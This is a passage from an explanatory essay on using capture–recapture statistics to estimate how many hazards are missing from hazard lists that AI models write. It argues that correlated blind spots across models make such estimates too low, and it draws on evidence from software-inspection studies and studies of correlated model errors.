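Capture–recapture estimates the size of an animal population from two visits. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many of a second catch have marks. Inspectors treat each reviewer's list of defects as a catch. If the lists contain *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> items and share *m*, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

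$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two models each list 20 hazards for the companion chatbot, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is (20 × 20)/16 = 25 hazards. Together the lists contain 24 different hazards, so only one seems to be missing.

But suppose that there are really 50 hazards. Two independent lists of 20 would share only about 8, and the formula would correctly give 50. The models shared 16 because they favor the same hazards. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of all *N* hazards on each list, and let *c* be the covariance, across those hazards, between being on one list and being on the other. The share of hazards on both lists is *ab* + *c*, so

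$$\hat{N} = \frac{N^2 ab}{N(ab + c)} = \frac{N}{1 + c/(ab)}$$

If the lists are independent, *c* is 0 and the estimate is right. If a hazard on one list is more likely to be on the other, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. Here *a* and *b* are both 0.4, so *ab* is 0.16. The same 32% of the hazards appear on both lists, so *c* is also 0.16 and the estimate is half the true number.

The table shows what happens as two lists of 20 become more alike while the true total stays at 50.

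| Hazards on both lists | Estimated total | Hazards on either list | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 32 | 18 | 18 |
| 12 | 33 | 28 | 5 | 22 |
| 16 | 25 | 24 | 1 | 26 |
| 19 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 29 |

As the lists converge, more hazards are missing and the formula reports fewer.

*Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes two causes of this dependence. An item's presence on one list can directly affect whether it appears on the other, as when a reviewer reads the model's list before writing their own. Dependence also arises when some items are easier to find than others, even if the people making the lists never communicate. Using separate sessions and models from separate companies removes the first cause but not the second, because some hazards, such as privacy, are easy for every model to find.

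The estimate can also be far too high if a team shows a second model the first list and asks only for additions, because the two lists will then overlap little.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that nobody can test for dependence directly with only two lists. A third list, such as one from customer support staff, can help. Suppose the staff write down 12 hazards and each model's list includes five of them. Independent models would have about two of these hazards in common. If they have all five in common, the team should distrust the estimate of 25. This check works only for hazards that the support staff could think of.

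The three estimators therefore support only narrow conclusions. A Good–Turing figure of 10% means that another entry from the same model and prompt will probably be a repeat. A Chao1 figure of 14 means that this model could name at least four more hazards. High overlap between two sources means that each adds little to the other. None of these results shows that few hazards are missing. A high estimate of missing hazards is a good reason to keep going, but a low one only suggests that the team should try a different source.

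### How the estimates did in software inspection

Software inspection provides the best test of these estimators because researchers sometimes know how many defects a document contains. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues used inspections by software professionals at NASA in 1994 and 1995. The inspectors worked separately on requirements documents, one of which described a cash machine and contained 29 known defects. The researchers ran six estimators on every combination of inspectors and compared the results with the true totals.

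The typical estimate of the number of defects was too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough to use, and with three, the best was off by more than 27%. With four or five, estimators that accounted for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Chao's estimators came closest on average but occasionally gave about four times the true number. Briand and colleagues warn that a low estimate may do much more harm than a high one, because it leads inspectors to stop too early.

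They recommend the jackknife, which estimates the number of unseen defects mainly from those found only once. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations favor the same method, though the field has little experience using it on real projects. In its simplest form, the jackknife adds the number of items seen once to the total, which gives 14 for the chatbot list, the same as Chao1.

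Researchers have tried several ways to correct the low estimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute them to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet, and report that a filter based on past experience helps. Scaling estimates by the error in earlier inspections is less promising, because *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limits to this approach and confirmed them with data. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) includes the correlation between inspectors in the formula, which did better in a numerical analysis than methods that assume independence.

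El Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about teams of two. In their simulations, using an estimator that lets inspectors differ in ability led to better decisions than a policy of never reinspecting a document. The estimator works well when its assumptions hold, but two models that favor the same hazards violate those assumptions.

An older method is to plant defects and count how many the testers find. If they find nine of ten planted defects and 18 real ones, the estimate is 20 real defects in total. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which again makes the estimate too low. A team that plants faults in a design document for a chatbot should expect the same bias.

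The inspectors in these studies were people, each with their own experience. Lists from several models are probably less independent of each other, so the recommendation to use four inspectors doesn't mean that four models are enough.

### Estimates for model output

Researchers have begun applying these formulas to language models, though no published study seems to have used them on a hazard list. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification (2025)* estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have. Counting the meanings in a small sample underestimates the total, so the paper adjusts the count using estimated coverage.

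In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao's method to decide how much longer to search for better prompts. Their program used web searches, a model's suggestions and another prompt optimizer to collect short instructions that improved a model's performance. It then estimated how many useful instructions it had not found and how much they would help. In tests on earlier runs, the predictions had negligible error up to eight instructions ahead.

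Spangher and colleagues say that their estimates cover only what further sampling from the three sources could still produce. They could check their predictions by continuing the search and measuring performance. A safety team can also continue its search to check how many more hazards the model names, but this won't reveal how many hazards the model would never name.

*Context Engineering (2026)* uses capture–recapture to interpret a case in which one AI tool wrote documents and another audited them. The auditor caught false citations and arithmetic mistakes that the first tool almost always missed. The paper takes the pattern across reviews as evidence that two or three structured passes find nearly all defects. But reviewers that share a blind spot would also stop finding new defects after a few passes.

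People seem better at supplying the rare items that the estimators depend on. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review (2026)*, people and models selected studies for a literature review. Seven of the 316 eligible studies appeared in only one of nine sets of selections, each time one made by a person. The paper notes that it can't count eligible studies that every workflow missed.

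### Evidence that models miss the same things

Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models readings from environmental sensors along with the safety limit for each. In 20 scenarios, every reading was below its limit but several were high at once. Workplace safety standards treat this as a possible hazard and add up each substance's concentration *C* as a share of its limit *L*:

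$$E = \sum_{i} \frac{C_i}{L_i}$$

A total above 1 is a concern for substances with similar effects on the body. In one example, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine particles and organic vapors were each at 80% to 82% of its limit, for a total of 3.23. Iqbal reports that the models typically described each reading as within the safe range and concluded that the room was safe.

The table shows average scores out of 1 for judging whether precautions were necessary and for recommending the right actions. The single-sensor scenarios had one reading over its limit.

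| Model | Judgment, single sensor | Judgment, several raised | Actions, single sensor | Actions, several raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.283 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.769 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek | 0.217 | 0.208 | 0.764 | 0.592 |
| Kimi | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.017 |

Iqbal contrasts the near-zero scores with scores of 0.975 to 1.000 on single-sensor scenarios, but those high scores are for the simpler task of comparing a number with its limit. On the harder questions, the models also did poorly with a single sensor, partly because the scoring rule required both a verdict and its justification. Iqbal calls the judgment scores lower bounds. The two "actions" columns give a fairer comparison. All five models did worse there when several readings were raised, though DeepSeek still recommended more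 than half of the right actions.

The scorer may also have undercounted correct answers. In the joint scenarios, the models scored only 0.000 to 0.292 for comparing readings with limits, though they had reportedly described the readings correctly. But a manual check of 30 responses agreed with the scorer. The scenarios were synthetic, and no industrial hygienist had checked the expected answers. The models are also old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

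The benchmark also tests how models judge readings they are given, which is easier than thinking of a hazard from nothing. Still, it shows how models from several companies can overlook the same kind of problem. For example, a companion chatbot's user might have somewhat longer conversations, call friends somewhat less and spend somewhat more. Each change might look normal, but together they could indicate that the user is in trouble. A list with one entry for each separate harm could miss this, and if five models agreed on the list, it would look complete.

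Larger studies measure how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

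Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. People might also converge on them, but Kim and colleagues did not test people. Their result about accuracy matters most for a safety team, because replacing several weak models with the best model from each company could improve every list and still make the lists' omissions more similar.

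*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into training made little difference. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If *k* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging them is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

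$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from different research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Both studies concern wrong answers, but models can also omit things consistently. In *Two Truths and A Lie? (2026)*, a model checked written requirements for several kinds of defect. It almost always missed incorrect requirements, and its miss rate varied little between runs (standard deviation 0.03). Capture–recapture on two of those runs could easily have suggested that few defects remained.

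### When a missing hazard is costly

Many missing hazards do little damage. The harm depends on how likely and severe a hazard is, whether a general safeguard would stop it anyway, and whether monitoring would reveal it in time. Let *g<sub>h</sub>* be the share of the harm that general safeguards would prevent, and *r<sub>h</sub>* the share of the remainder that monitoring would prevent. The expected harm from hazards missing from list *L* is then

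$$R_{\text{missed}} = \sum_{h \notin L} p_h s_h (1 - g_h)(1 - r_h)$$

This refines the earlier formula for missed harm, which assumed that nothing would stop an unlisted hazard. The figures below are invented and cover five hazards of a companion chatbot.

| Hazard | Chance in a year × harm | Stopped by general safeguards | Rest stopped by monitoring | Harm left if unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
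| Privacy leak | 20% × 100 = 20 | 50% | 20% | 8.0 |
| Foul-mouthed replies | 90% × 10 = 9 | 80% | 50% | 0.9 |
| Pressure to spend money | 50% × 20 = 10 | 0% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Replies that encourage self-harm | 5% × 1,000 = 50 | 60% | 10% | 18.0 |
| Withdrawal from friends | 30% × 100 = 30 | 0% | 10% | 27.0 |

Two lists that each include three of the five hazards have the same recall, 60%, but can miss different amounts of expected harm. A list with privacy, self-harm and withdrawal misses hazards that account for 2.9 units of expected harm, while a list with privacy, foul-mouthed replies and pressure to spend misses 45 units, more than 15 times as much.

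Leaving withdrawal off the list would do the most damage in this example, although self-harm has a higher expected harm. A filter for dangerous replies could stop many messages about self-harm even if nobody had listed the hazard, but no single message causes someone to lose touch with friends. General safeguards work best when a harm passes through something they already control, such as a reply, a payment or a login.

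Monitoring works best when a harm leaves a visible trace, builds up gradually and can be undone. Users complain about unexpected charges, and the company can refund the money. Withdrawal from friends is harder to detect because it looks like enthusiastic use of the app. Grief over the service closing appears only after the closure, when the company may have no staff left to respond. Monitoring is also weaker against misuse, because a person defrauding lonely users will try to make the conversations look ordinary.

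Monitoring may also miss hazards that were left off the list. If the model that wrote the list never thought of withdrawal as a harm, it may not recognize withdrawal when it reviews conversations either, and *r<sub>h</sub>* could be near zero. In *Catching One in Five (2026)*, a model judge caught 22% of the problem patterns that human reviewers identified in one batch of tests on AI agents that handle transactions, and none of 23 confirmed defects in another. Further review confirmed 85 defects, most of them severe, including errors involving money. A team can reduce its dependence on the model by having people read a random sample of conversations without seeing the hazard list or the model's flags.
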